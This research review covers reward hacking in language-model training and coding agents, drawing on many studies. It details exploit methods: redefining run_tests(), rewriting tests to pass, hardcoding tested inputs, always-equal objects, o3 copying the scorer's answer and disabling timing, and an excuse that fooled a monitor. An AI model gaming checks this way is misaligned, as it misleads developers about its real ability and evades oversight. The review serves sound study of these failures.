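Lyu and colleagues then raised $p$ directly by fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the exploits. Exploitation now took hold in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems, but in none of 12 runs on easy ones. In all 12 runs where it took hold, the first pattern to spread was the one with the highest *exposure*, which is the starting rate multiplied by the judge's acceptance rate and the number of attempts per step. The pattern with the highest acceptance rate spread first in only six of them. Each pattern that spread first had received between 234 and 804 rewards before it took hold.

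These runs are the best evidence that a higher $p$ matters, because the researchers set $p$ themselves and kept the judge the same. However, in one of their tests, patterns with more examples in the fine-tuning data won more often, but the trend fell just short of statistical significance (p-value = 0.056).

### A few bad examples

Nobody has to plant exploits deliberately. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a small test environment built around an arithmetic game. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it can edit both the file with the problem and the file with the test. It can pass by solving the problem, changing the target to a number it can reach, or rewriting the test so that it always returns True. The reward depends on whether the test passes, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. A separate check, not used in training, shows whether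 the arithmetic is right.

Two of the eight models trained this way learned to exploit the gap. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct ended up doing so in about 60% of its answers, always by changing the target. The other six got better at the arithmetic.

Khalifa and colleagues next took models that had not learned to exploit the gap and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, and about 1.2% of these were cheats. After this fine-tuning, several models began exploiting the gap within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a 96% exploit rate. It almost always rewrote the test, as some of o4-mini's cheats had done. When the researchers removed the cheats before fine-tuning and repeated the reinforcement learning, exploits stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the problems correctly.

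The reward was the same with and without the cheats, so the difference must come from what the model had learned beforehand. But prior examples don't guarantee exploitation, since Llama-3.1-8B saw the same contaminated data and its rate of exploitation stayed near zero.

### Why one environment produced exploits and another did not

Qwen3-4B quickly learned to exploit a different checker flaw in its training environment, without seeing any examples. The model solved LeetCode programming problems and was told that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate its solution, but not that it could define this function itself and so replace the real tests. Before training, the model exploited this flaw or tried to in 0.09% of answers. After 80 to 100 steps, exploiting it had become the usual behavior in every run, and the trained models did so on 79% of evaluation problems. On another 14%, they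 solved the problem correctly but still wrote their own evaluation function. When the flaw was absent during training, the exploit rate stayed at about zero.

At the starting rate, the model would have produced only about 20 exploits in the first 90 steps, so each success must have made the next more likely. The starting exposure was at most 0.23 rewarded exploits per step, far below 1.92, the lowest exposure at which any pattern took hold in the main runs of Lyu and colleagues. Clearly, 1.92 is not a general threshold.

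EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, had the opposite experience. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes an environment with about 750 programming problems and 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own faulty verifier. The easiest exploit was to insert a particular string as a comment, and a harder one was to alter the test inputs so that the expected answers changed too. Hints in the problem descriptions made it possible in principle to work out each flaw.

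EleutherAI trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, using different settings and mixtures of exploits. In some runs the model received feedback on its first attempt and could try again. Exploits still emerged very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told the model to look for them. In the run that EleutherAI shows, the difference between the faulty and secure verifiers' rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Many of the apparent exploits were genuine attempts at a solution, with bugs that weak tests had missed.

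The two environments differ in several ways that could explain this.

- **Reuse.** Replacing `run_tests()` works on every problem, so every success reinforces the same behaviour. With 26 exploits, a trick that pays on one problem often earns nothing on the next.
- **Ease of discovery.** The LeetCode prompt names the function that the model has to replace. Some of EleutherAI's exploits require several deliberate steps, which a model is less likely to hit on by chance.
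- **The model.** EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models don't readily carry a tendency to exploit from one problem to another. After fine-tuning on 13 kinds of exploit, GPT-OSS 20B used unfamiliar ones about 25% of the time without being asked, while Qwen3 32B did so less than 5% of the time.
- **The prompt.** Asking for exploits raised the rate in EleutherAI's runs. Wording may also matter in subtler ways. When the LeetCode prompt explained that `run_tests()` checks assertions and raises an error on failure, the exploit rate after training was only about 21%. This was a single run, but it suggests that a fuller description doesn't always encourage exploitation.

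Reuse seems the most promising explanation, because it would account for a Qwen3 model quickly learning one exploit while larger models in the same family struggled to learn 26. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so this is a guess. EleutherAI's multi-turn runs are weak evidence either way, since exploits were rare with and without feedback.

Model size also matters. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a size threshold in its coding environment, where Qwen2.5-1.5B exploited gaps only 8% of the time. Yet a model of the same size learned to answer "{" in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. A small model may be unable to carry out the harder exploits.

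Even in a single environment, the starting rate alone doesn't determine when exploits take over. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 training runs on LeetCode problems, most of them with the `run_tests()` flaw. Some models with a higher starting rate took longer to reach the point where half their answers were exploits. More attempts per problem could make models reach that point sooner, as the formula suggests. Problem orderings that Deng and colleagues chose with a simulator delayed that point by 97% on average, compared with four standard orderings. Models tended to reach it sooner when easy problems came first, perhaps because the later, harder problems produced few correct answers to compete with the exploits.

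### Do the habits persist after training?

Exploits learned in training would matter less if they disappeared in new settings. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models in eight settings. Each pair was a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, such as DeepSeek V3 and R1. The settings included programming problems with one wrong test, a sales job with an unreachable quota, and a data-entry job with one missing task description.

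The exploit rate was higher after reinforcement learning in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the other settings. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites a similar comparison on a benchmark for models that use tools. DeepSeek-V3 exploited the benchmark in 0.6% of cases, and R1-Zero, a related model trained with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%.

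These comparisons are weaker evidence about binary rewards than the controlled training runs are. All the models in the four pairs were trained with RLVR on tasks that included mathematics and code, but some were also trained with rewards from learned models, and the Olmo pair also differed by another training method. We also don't know which gaps, if any, the training verifiers contained. Greater ability could explain part of the increase, since some of the earlier models struggled to get far enough in the data-entry task to exploit it. The programming settings also showed the expected and actual output of every test after each attempt, so the measured rates reflect detailed feedback during use as well as training.

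### What detail could add

An error message doesn't change the binary reward for an exploit, but it can change how often the model attempts one. If a message raised $p$ from 0.001 to 0.05, the share of groups containing an exploit would rise from 1.6% to 56%, giving training far more exploits to reinforce. Partial credit differs because it changes the reward itself.

Detailed feedback can also reduce exploitation by helping the model solve the task. Suppose feedback turns a group with one exploit and no correct answers into a group with one exploit and seven correct answers. The exploit's advantage falls from +3.9 to +1, and the same update now reinforces the correct answers too. Whether feedback increases exploitation during training should therefore depend on whether it raises the rate of exploits more than the rate of honest solutions.

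The closest test of this idea comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained two Olmo and two GPT-OSS models on programming problems with three known flaws in the checker. The reward depended mainly on passing the tests, and the researchers varied how the models learned about the flaws. When the prompt described the flaws and told the models not to use them, all four models learned to exploit them under most training settings. When the information came only from earlier fine-tuning on about 70,000 synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to exploit the flaws, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The GPT-OSS models also learned to exploit them when the researchers added the description back to the prompt.

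For the GPT-OSS models, then, the difference came from information in the prompt, since the test-based reward stayed the same. But the prompt explained how each exploit worked. A failing test or an error trace usually reveals much less about the checker, so its effect on $p$ should be smaller.

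## Does a more detailed training signal lead to more exploitation?

Developers can build extra information into the training signal instead of putting it in the prompt. Partial credit replaces a single verdict with a score, while self-distillation trains a model on the text of its error messages. One model trained with partial credit learned to print fixed strings instead of attempting the problem, although partial credit improved accuracy in other experiments. Training on error messages could plausibly teach a model to special-case the tests, but no one seems to have published a measurement of how often this happens.

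### A constant answer against an honest crash

Suppose ten tests check the leap-year program: one for 1900, one for 2000 and one for each year from 2019 to 2026. Only three of these are leap years, so a program that always answers False passes seven tests. A program that implements the full calendar rule and is correct except for one missing bracket passes none, because it doesn't run.

The reward for these programs depends on how the designer gives partial credit. One method sets the reward to the share of tests passed, and another gives a flat 0.2 to any program that runs but produces a wrong answer. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) assigns rewards in stages: 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without an error, 0.6 for printing anything, and up to 0.4 more in proportion to the tests passed.

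| Program | Pass/fail | Share of tests | 0.2 for running | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar rule | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Calendar rule with a missing bracket | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always False | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.88 |
| True if divisible by 4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.96 |

Partial credit gives the crude rule a higher score than a program that crashes, as intended. But it also gives a high score to the program that always returns False, which contains no idea to build on.

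The verifier rejects that program, so it isn't an exploit. If a model learns to write such programs, its measured accuracy falls, whereas exploits can inflate it. Partial credit could encourage both, but a study that reports only accuracy will mostly detect the rejected programs.

GRPO can strongly reinforce a program that earns only a little partial credit. Suppose one attempt in a group of four is a constant program that always answers False, and the other three crash. The constant program gets an advantage of +1.73 whether it earned 0.7 or 0.2, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. A correct program would get the same advantage if the other three attempts earned nothing. The amount of partial credit matters when the group also contains a correct program. With rewards of 1, 0.2, 0 and 0, the constant program's advantage is −0.24, but with 1, 0.7, 0 and 0 it is +0.63.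 A small amount of partial credit therefore does the most harm on problems the model can't yet solve, which are the ones partial credit is supposed to help with.

### What shaping theory guarantees

Bonuses for progress caused trouble long before language models. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. It received a bonus for moving closer and no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

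They proved which bonuses are safe. Give every state $s$ of the task a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. Whenever action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, add the bonus

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. Adding this bonus never changes which policies (ways of choosing actions) are optimal. For any other form of bonus, there is some task on which it does.

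The agent loses the bonus again when the task ends. Suppose an agent can revise its program several times, $\gamma$ is 1, and the potential is the share of tests that the current program passes. Submitting the always-False program raises the potential from 0 to 0.7, which gives the agent a bonus of 0.7. In a task that ends, the final state must have a potential of zero, so an agent that stops there loses the 0.7 and finishes with nothing. If it goes on to write a correct program, it gains another 0.3, loses 1 at the end, and keeps only the ordinary reward for passing.

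A reward based on the share of tests passed gives a bonus for partial progress without later deducting it. With the deduction, the bonus would have no effect on training when a model writes just one complete answer. All answers to a prompt start from the same state, so their bonuses and deductions add up to the same total, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group mean. Partial credit can therefore distinguish between two failed answers in a group only if it breaks the theorem's conditions. The same is true of a reward based on the share of proof obligations met in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

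A reward without the guarantee can still be harmless, because a program that passes every test still earns the most and the best possible answer stays the same. The problem arises when success is uncertain. If a model's attempts at a full solution pass 30% of the time and crash otherwise, they earn 0.3 on average, while a program that always returns False earns 0.7 every time, so a model at that level of ability does better with the constant answer.

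The theorem also does not protect against gaps in the specification, because it preserves whatever was optimal under the original reward. If a program that hard-codes the tested leap years passes the original tests, it remains optimal after any amount of safe shaping.

### Fixed strings and copied tests

In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to solve competitive programming problems in Lua, a language with relatively little training data. Besides runs with the usual pass/fail reward, they did two that gave a reward of 0.2 to programs that ran without an error but printed a wrong answer. In those two runs, the average partial reward rose faster than the average full reward. In the outputs they inspected, the models often called their answer a "draft" and ignored the problem, for example by printing only "0".

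On 105 held-out problems, these two models solved 13.3% and 15.6%, compared with 24.8% for the model trained on pass/fail. The difference was smaller on a second benchmark, where they scored 18.6% and 20.2% against 23.0%. This smaller difference could be noise, since two other pass/fail runs with the same group size and temperature scored 19.9% and 21.6%.

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues don't say how many answers were fixed strings, so the evidence consists of examples and a drop in accuracy. It is still fairly convincing, because the behaviour would be expected from how the reward is calculated. Before training, the model solved only about 11% of the second benchmark's problems in Lua. In a group where fewer than a fifth of the answers are correct, a reward of 0.2 can be above the mean, and GRPO then reinforces the answers that earned it.

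They also tried rewarding models for passing only the public tests, which are the examples in the problem statement. The models were very likely to learn to hard-code those tests. This is closer to an exploit, since the programs satisfied real checks without solving the problem. However, models can learn to do this without partial credit. In *The Weakest Link* (2026), a model with 0.5 billion parameters was trained on a pass/fail reward, with the unit tests in its prompt. It reached a pass rate of 92.0% by copying the tests into its code. In both cases, the models could see the tests that earned the reward.

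### Does partial credit help models solve more problems?

Other comparisons measured accuracy rather than exploits, and their results conflict. For *Magistral* (2025), a report on its first reasoning models, the French company Mistral trained a 24-billion-parameter model for 250 steps, using either a pass/fail reward or the share of tests passed. With the share reward, the team discarded about a third as much data, because fewer groups had identical rewards. But the model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems, and its answers grew longer more slowly during training. The report suggests that partial rewards may give a false signal to incorrect solutions. This fits the always-False example, but lower accuracy alone doesn't show that the model wrote such programs.

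Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, found the opposite. They trained Qwen3-4B-2507, which initially solved 55.2% of a recent set of LiveCodeBench problems. Training with a pass/fail reward left it at 55.4%, while a linear partial reward raised it to 59.9% and a squared one to 61.6%. The squared reward is

$$R = \left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^2$$

where $n$ is the number of tests and $k$ is the number that the program passes before its first failure. If the leap-year tests run from the newest year to the oldest, the always-False program passes 2026 and 2025, fails on 2024 and earns 0.04. The crude rule passes nine tests and earns 0.81. This separates the two programs much better than the share of tests does, but it depends on the order. If the tests start with 1900, the crude rule fails immediately and earns nothing, and the always-False program comes out slightly ahead with 0.01.

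Fu and colleagues argue that squaring discourages models from hacking the early tests. Their comparison doesn't test this, although their training data would have been a good place to look for such hacking. After the model failed a problem, a later training prompt could show it one failing test from the suite that determined the reward, including the input, the expected output and the program's output. By hard-coding the answer for that input, the model could get the program to its next failure and raise its score. Under pass/fail, this would raise the score only if the program had no other faults. The higher accuracy on new problems suggests that such patches did not dominate training, but some may have occurred.

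The two comparisons used different models, problems and ways of calculating partial credit, so it isn't clear why they disagree. Partial credit may help when a pass/fail reward can do little more to improve the model. In *RefineRL*, pass/fail training barely improved the model, so almost any additional signal might have helped.

Even without constant answers, the share of tests can be a poor guide because most tests are easy. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, measured this on TACO, a collection of programming problems. For 53% of the problems, more than nine in ten tests were ones that Qwen3-8B passed over 80% of the time before training. A program can therefore beat its group's average by getting a few more easy tests right, without making any progress on the hard ones. Their method, VeRPO, gives test $j$ the weight

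$$w_j = \frac{e^{-\alpha\rho_j}}{N(\rho_j)+\delta}$$

Here $\rho_j$ is the share of current attempts that pass the test, and $N(\rho_j)$ estimates how many tests have a similar pass rate. The constant $\alpha$ controls how much extra a hard test is worth, and $\delta$ prevents division by very small numbers. Suppose 90% of attempts pass each of nine leap-year tests, but only 10% pass a tenth test, for the year 1900. With $\alpha = 1$, the 1900 test is worth about 20 times as much as each of the others, and more than twice as much as all nine combined. VeRPO adds a separate reward for passing the whole suite.

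With up to four attempts per problem, a model trained on plain pass/fail rewards solved 31.6% of a set of Codeforces contest problems. Using only the share of tests passed as the reward reduced this to 29.4%, while the full VeRPO method raised it to 40.4%. Some of that improvement came from VeRPO's change to the reward for a full pass. Without partial credit, the method still solved 34.7%. Adding unweighted partial credit raised this to 35.8%, about one percentage point, and weighting it added nearly five more. Partial credit also made more of the data usable. Under pass/fail, typically 60% to 70% of groups had identical rewards, compared with under 25% for most of VeRPO's training. These figures again measure accuracy and efficiency, not whether more of the passing programs were exploits.

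Weighting by difficulty carries a risk that these experiments did not examine: a test can have a low pass rate because it is wrong, and the formula weights it as if it were hard. Suppose the 1900 test wrongly expects True. Most programs that apply the century rule will fail it, so its pass rate may be low, which would give it the largest weight in the suite. With the same numbers as before, the correct calendar rule would then earn only 31% of the available partial credit, compared with 90% under equal weights.

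A designer could also multiply partial credit by a gate, which is 0 if a change breaks any existing behaviour and 1 otherwise. A patch that passes three of four new tests by breaking an old feature would then score 0 instead of 0.75. The gate would do little against special cases, though, because an exception for 1900 leaves the answer for every other year unchanged.

### Training on the text of an error

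In Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), the method that Hübotter and colleagues published in January 2026, the student is the model without the feedback and the teacher is the same model with it. In the coding experiments, training used 131 contest problems and a random half of each problem's tests, and evaluation used the full set of tests. Training repeats these steps:

1. The student writes eight answers to a problem, and the verifier runs the training tests on each one.
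2. For each failed answer, the program builds a prompt for the teacher. If another answer in the group passed, the prompt includes it under the label "Correct solution". If none passed, the prompt includes the error text, which can give the failing input, the program's output and the expected output.
3. The teacher rescores the student's answer, including the alternative tokens at each position, and an update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher doesn't write an answer of its own.

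The training objective, which the update makes smaller, is

$$L(\theta) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $x$ is the task, $f$ is the feedback, $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to position $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$. The KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero when they match. The update holds the teacher's probabilities fixed, so that the teacher doesn't simply learn to ignore the feedback. The teacher also runs on a slowly changing copy of the weights, because training eventually broke down without this.

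A token's advantage is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If the student gives a token a 10% chance and the teacher gives it 40%, its advantage is about +1.39. If the probabilities are reversed, it is about −1.39.

SDPO was more accurate than GRPO on these problems and needed only a quarter as many generated answers to match GRPO's final result. It also worked on problems where a pass/fail reward has nothing to reinforce. On nine very hard problems, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53% of cases, compared with 42% for repeated sampling and 36% for showing the model its earlier feedback without training. But the benefit depends on a model's ability to interpret feedback, and SDPO did worse than GRPO with the small Qwen2.5-1.5B.

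The error text accounted for only part of these gains. After 60 steps, the model reached 39.9% when the teacher saw only error text, 42.6% when it saw only passing answers from the same group, and 48.3% when it saw both. In another setting, the text didn't help. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) applied SDPO to KernelBench, a benchmark of GPU programs, and scored 26.3% with execution feedback and 30.4% without it. The version with feedback did worse in all three pairs of runs, though scores varied widely between pairs.

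### If the teacher special-cases the test

Suppose all eight students' answers are `return year % 4 == 0`, and the error message gives 1900 as the failing input and False as the expected output. The teacher might then favour the century rule, as the designers of the training want, or it might favour an exception for 1900.

In that case, training first changes the start of the function. The teacher makes `if` more likely and `return` less likely, and the student's probabilities shift the same way. The student doesn't learn to write `if year == 1900` yet, because the teacher only scores continuations of what the student has already written. Later, when some of the student's answers begin with `if year ==`, the teacher still has 1900 in its prompt and can make 1900 more likely. After enough rounds, the student could write the exception without seeing any feedback.

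Up to this point, no program containing the exception has had to pass the tests. SDPO follows the teacher's probabilities, whether or not they lead to a higher reward. This lets it make progress on problems the model has never solved, but it could also make a rare exploit common enough to succeed. A pass/fail reward, by contrast, can only reinforce an exploit the model has already produced.

Once a program with the exception passes, SDPO could spread the exception further, because the program then appears under "Correct solution" in the teacher's prompt for every failed answer in the group. GRPO would also reinforce the exploit and make the failed answers less likely, but it wouldn't show a teacher what to replace them with.

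It is harder to predict whether the habit would carry over to other tasks. Without the message, the student has no information about which input failed, so it has to learn from the averaged guidance of many teachers that were given different information. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) cites work that attributes failures of self-distillation in mathematics to this averaging.

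*PAST* (2026) proves that a student may learn nothing from a perfect teacher. In a version of its example, the task is to write ten identical binary digits. The student writes random digits and succeeds once in 512 attempts on average. The teacher knows the last digit of the student's answer and always recommends that digit, so it would succeed every time if it wrote the answer itself. But the student can't see the last digit in advance, and it is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the advice at each position averages to an even split, which is what the student does already. The proof uses a different direction of the KL divergence than SDPO's coding experiments do, so it applies to them only by analogy. By that analogy, the effects of failing inputs that vary from task to task should largely average out, leaving at most a general tendency to add exceptions.

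Averaging offers much less protection when the same tasks repeat. If each SDPO step used a batch of 32 problems, 80 steps took the model through the 131 problems about 20 times, with the same tests each time. The student could learn to associate the leap-year task with 1900. *DemoPSD* (2026) argues that this kind of leakage grows as training continues, because useful corrections dominate at first but the student later begins to link particular prompts with information that only the teacher had. The risk of special cases should therefore be highest with few tasks, fixed tests and many repetitions.

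The kind of information matters too. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, considers information safe if the student could reconstruct it from what it sees when the teacher is absent. The century rule meets this standard because a model may know the calendar, but the fact that the test suite contains 1900 and not 1800 does not. The review ranks information as riskier the more it presupposes the solution, and calls error feedback partial and conditional. By its criterion, one error message can contain both safe and unsafe information.

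### When the second answer must earn its reward

The method that Song and colleagues published in February 2026 handles special cases differently. The model writes a complete second answer after reading a critique, and training makes that answer more or less likely in response to the original prompt alone. Its advantage is

$$A_i = R(y_i') - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R(y_j)$$

where $y_i'$ is a second answer, $R$ is the reward, and $y_1$ to $y_N$ are the first answers in the group. Suppose one of eight first answers passes. A second answer with an exception for 1900 gets +0.875 if it passes and −0.125 if it fails. Unlike SDPO, this method discourages special cases that don't work. It rewards the ones that do, just as it rewards correct programs.

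Song and colleagues compare second answers with the average of the first ones because, if they compared second answers with each other, the signal would disappear whenever all of them passed, even if the model still needed the critique. But this choice also reinforces a shared exploit more strongly. If the feedback leads all eight second answers to the same exception, each gets +0.875 instead of zero. Their experiments used reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing, with critiques from a judge, so the results don't show how the method would behave with failing tests as feedback.

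Hübotter and colleagues report no exploit rate for SDPO, and no later study appears to have measured one. They could easily make a first estimate because they used only half of the tests in training. They could measure the share of programs that pass those tests but fail the rest, then compare it with GRPO's. Another run with the expected outputs removed from the error messages would help show whether the more detailed feedback caused any difference.

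## Do coding agents game tests more when they see which tests fail?

Even without further training, agents exploit tests far more often when they can see what the tests contain. It is still unknown whether a list of failing tests leads to more exploits than a bare "fail", because the experiments that measured exploits changed something else along with the level of detail in the feedback, usually the number of attempts or the access to test files.

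### Tests that contradict the task

Zhong and colleagues built their benchmark, *ImpossibleBench*, by adding wrong requirements to existing tests so that every pass would be an exploit. The changed tests are much like the leap-year test that expects True for 1900. In the "one-off" version, a language model changed the expected value in a single test. In the "conflicting" version, the model copied a test and gave the copy a different expected value, so the same input had to produce two different answers.

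They made both versions for 349 repository tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 short problems from LiveCodeBench. For the repository tasks, they discarded any altered test that the original fix or an empty change could pass.

In the main experiments, agents could read and edit the tests, submit up to ten times, and see after each submission which tests had failed. Their instructions were not to modify the tests and to stop if they found a flawed one. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off repository tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems.

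The agents cheated to pass the tests in four main ways. They edited the tests, or they wrote code that recognized the test's input and returned a special answer, counted calls to a function and changed its answer on the second call, or returned an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with. On the conflicting repository tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their exploits, while GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of theirs.

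An agent that can write to the test file can edit or delete a test without knowing why it failed, but it needs to know the input and the expected answer to special-case a test.

### Ten submissions instead of one

Zhong and colleagues compared repeated submissions with a single one. Repeated submissions raised the average exploit rate across models on the conflicting repository tasks from 33% to 38%. They also raised the pass rate on the original tasks, where an honest pass is possible, from 80% to 83%, but not all of these passes were honest. The researchers inspected some of the runs on original tasks that a monitoring model had flagged, and most were real attempts to cheat.

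An agent with ten submissions gets both more attempts and a report after each failure, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The report probably added little information, because agents could already open the test files and the example prompt for the repository tasks includes the command that runs the tests. The five-point rise may therefore come mostly from the extra attempts. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models become more inclined to cheat after their honest attempts fail. To isolate the effect of detail, an experiment would have to hide the test files, give every agent ten submissions, and tell half the agents only "fail" after a failed submission.

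### Hidden and read-only tests

Hiding the tests brought the exploit rate close to zero. Most of the few remaining passes seemed to come from programs that the agent had made general enough to handle unexpected tests. But hiding the tests also lowered performance on the original tasks.

As a compromise, the researchers made the tests read-only by letting agents read the files and undoing any edits before scoring. Honest performance recovered, and exploits fell most for models such as Claude Opus 4.1 that relied on editing tests. Agents could still special-case the tests or return objects that compare as equal to everything.

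This is good evidence that information matters when a test is wrong. Hiding a test stops agents from reading or editing it, whereas read-only access prevents only editing, so the exploits that remained in the read-only condition must have depended on what the agents could read. Agents with hidden tests may have been just as willing to cheat, but they had almost no way to find out which wrong answer would pass. We also don't know whether one counterexample would have helped the agents as much as the whole test file.

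### Instructions and a way to stop

The prompt's wording mattered much more than the number of submissions, at least on short problems. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts, each containing the test code, on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems.

- **Prompt A** asked the model to implement the function and pass all the tests.
- **Prompt B** left out the request to pass the tests.
- **Prompt C** asked the model to point out flawed tests, and added that a correct implementation mattered more than passing them.
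- **Prompt D** told the model to stop if it found a flawed test, explain the flaw, and not write code to fit it.

All four prompts told the model not to modify the tests. GPT-5's exploit rate fell from 92% with a loose prompt to 1% with prompt D, and o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. Both models stayed above 85% with prompt B, so leaving out the request to pass the tests wasn't enough. The choice of prompt made no statistically significant difference to performance on the original problems.

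The models saw the same tests under every prompt, so this large change came from the instructions alone. Wording had less effect on the repository tasks, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

Another experiment let agents that found an error in the task submit the text `flag_for_human_intervention`, which ended the run. On the conflicting repository tasks, this option cut GPT-5's exploit rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss of performance on the original tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's exploit rate changed much less. If agents are allowed to finish by reporting a problem, more detail about a wrong test need not produce more exploits, because an agent can use that detail to report how the test contradicts the task.

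Exploits in large repositories are also hard to spot afterwards. Monitoring models caught 86% to 89% of exploits on the LiveCodeBench problems but only 42% to 65% on the repository tasks. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 said it followed a wrong test to preserve "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted the explanation.

### Exploits on problems that agents can solve

Gabor and colleagues mostly used problems with a correct solution, which is closer to ordinary work than an impossible task, where an agent can only fail, report the problem or cheat. Their agents worked for up to ten minutes in a folder that contained the problem, an empty solution file, the test cases and a script to run them. The script stopped at the first failure and printed the input, the program's output and the expected output. Agents could also open or edit any of these files.

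| Agent | Hardcoded answers, 145 problems with sound tests | Rough heuristics, same problems | Hardcoded answers, 9 problems with faulty tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Even with full counterexamples and an open test file, the agents rarely hardcoded answers when an honest solution existed. Claude Code's heuristics are harder to judge. One program solved small inputs by brute force and printed 0 for all larger ones, on the assumption that 0 was usually right. This could be a poor but honest attempt or a bet on what the tests contain.

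Some of Claude Code's programs hardcoded answers to only a few of the tests and failed the others, so a study of only the passing programs would miss them.

Gabor and colleagues suggest that Claude Code's rate may be higher because it often makes many small edits, while Gemini tends to think for a long time before writing anything. Claude Code therefore gets more reminders that its tests are failing, and more chances to cheat. This explanation again combines the effects of feedback and number of attempts, which the study couldn't separate because no group received less detailed replies.

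The researchers also ran GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 in a shared framework whose script could report up to three failures instead of one. This provides a slightly closer comparison, though it wasn't designed as one. GPT-5's exploit rates were similar to those in Codex. Sonnet 4's rate was higher on the faulty problems and similar on the others. But the tools and reasoning settings also changed, and a rate based on nine problems can easily change by chance.

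Models exploited faulty tests far more often in Gabor and colleagues' study than in Zhong and colleagues' *ImpossibleBench*. GPT-5 exploited four of the nine problems with faulty tests, and Sonnet 4 exploited three. On the altered LiveCodeBench problems in *ImpossibleBench*, with tools available, GPT-5 exploited close to 0% and Sonnet 4 about 5%. Gabor and colleagues suspect that models are more willing to hardcode a valid but arbitrary answer, which some of their faulty tests require, than a wrong one. The strict instructions in *ImpossibleBench* could explain the difference equally well.

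### When the scoring code is visible

An agent can learn how the checker works by reading the scoring code, but a failing input reveals only one test. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that an early version of OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks in which the model could see the entire scoring function. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run.

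METR suggests that visible scoring code is easier to bypass and may also prime the model to think of bypassing it. In one of o3's exploits, the task was to write a fast program for a graphics processor, and the scorer would compare the program's output with a known correct answer. o3's program searched the running scorer for the answer the scorer had already calculated and returned that. It also disabled the step that made the timing accurate, so the program appeared to finish almost instantly. A list of failing inputs would not have revealed either weakness in the scorer.

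RE-Bench and HCAST differed in more than visibility, however. METR notes that the RE-Bench tasks may be harder and that the agent used different supporting software on them. On RE-Bench, people also read every run in the three groups of tasks where suspiciously high scores had led them to discover cheating, while on HCAST they reviewed only the runs that another model had flagged. A more thorough search would find more exploits, but it seems unlikely to account for a factor of 43.

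Instructions did almost nothing to stop o3 from cheating on one RE-Bench task. METR added various requests to solve the problem as intended or not to cheat, and ran each prompt 20 times. o3 still planned an exploit in most runs, including 14 of the 20 where the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with real research. The strict prompt that nearly eliminated GPT-5's exploits on short problems had also worked less well on o3, so clear instructions are not a dependable substitute for blocking the model's access to the scorer.

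### Replies that only name the failing tests

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, gave agents much less information. They asked GitHub's Copilot coding agent to recreate an interactive table, built with the web framework React, as a reusable library for another framework, Angular. Users of the table can sort rows, select them and resize columns. A suite of 222 browser tests compared the result with the original. When the agent ran the suite, it saw each test's name and whether the test passed, but never the test's code.

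The test names still revealed some information, such as the expected value in "cell height is 34px (smaller than medium 44px)". The agent also had the original table's source code, so the names revealed little about the correct behaviour, but they did show which parts of it the tests checked. Because every reply contained 222 separate results, the earlier bound on leaked information gives no useful guarantee.

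The browser tests needed a demo application to display the library's table, and the agent wrote both the library and the demo. The suite had a coverage gap because it never checked whether the demo used the library. A demo with its own sorting code passes the same tests as one that calls the library.

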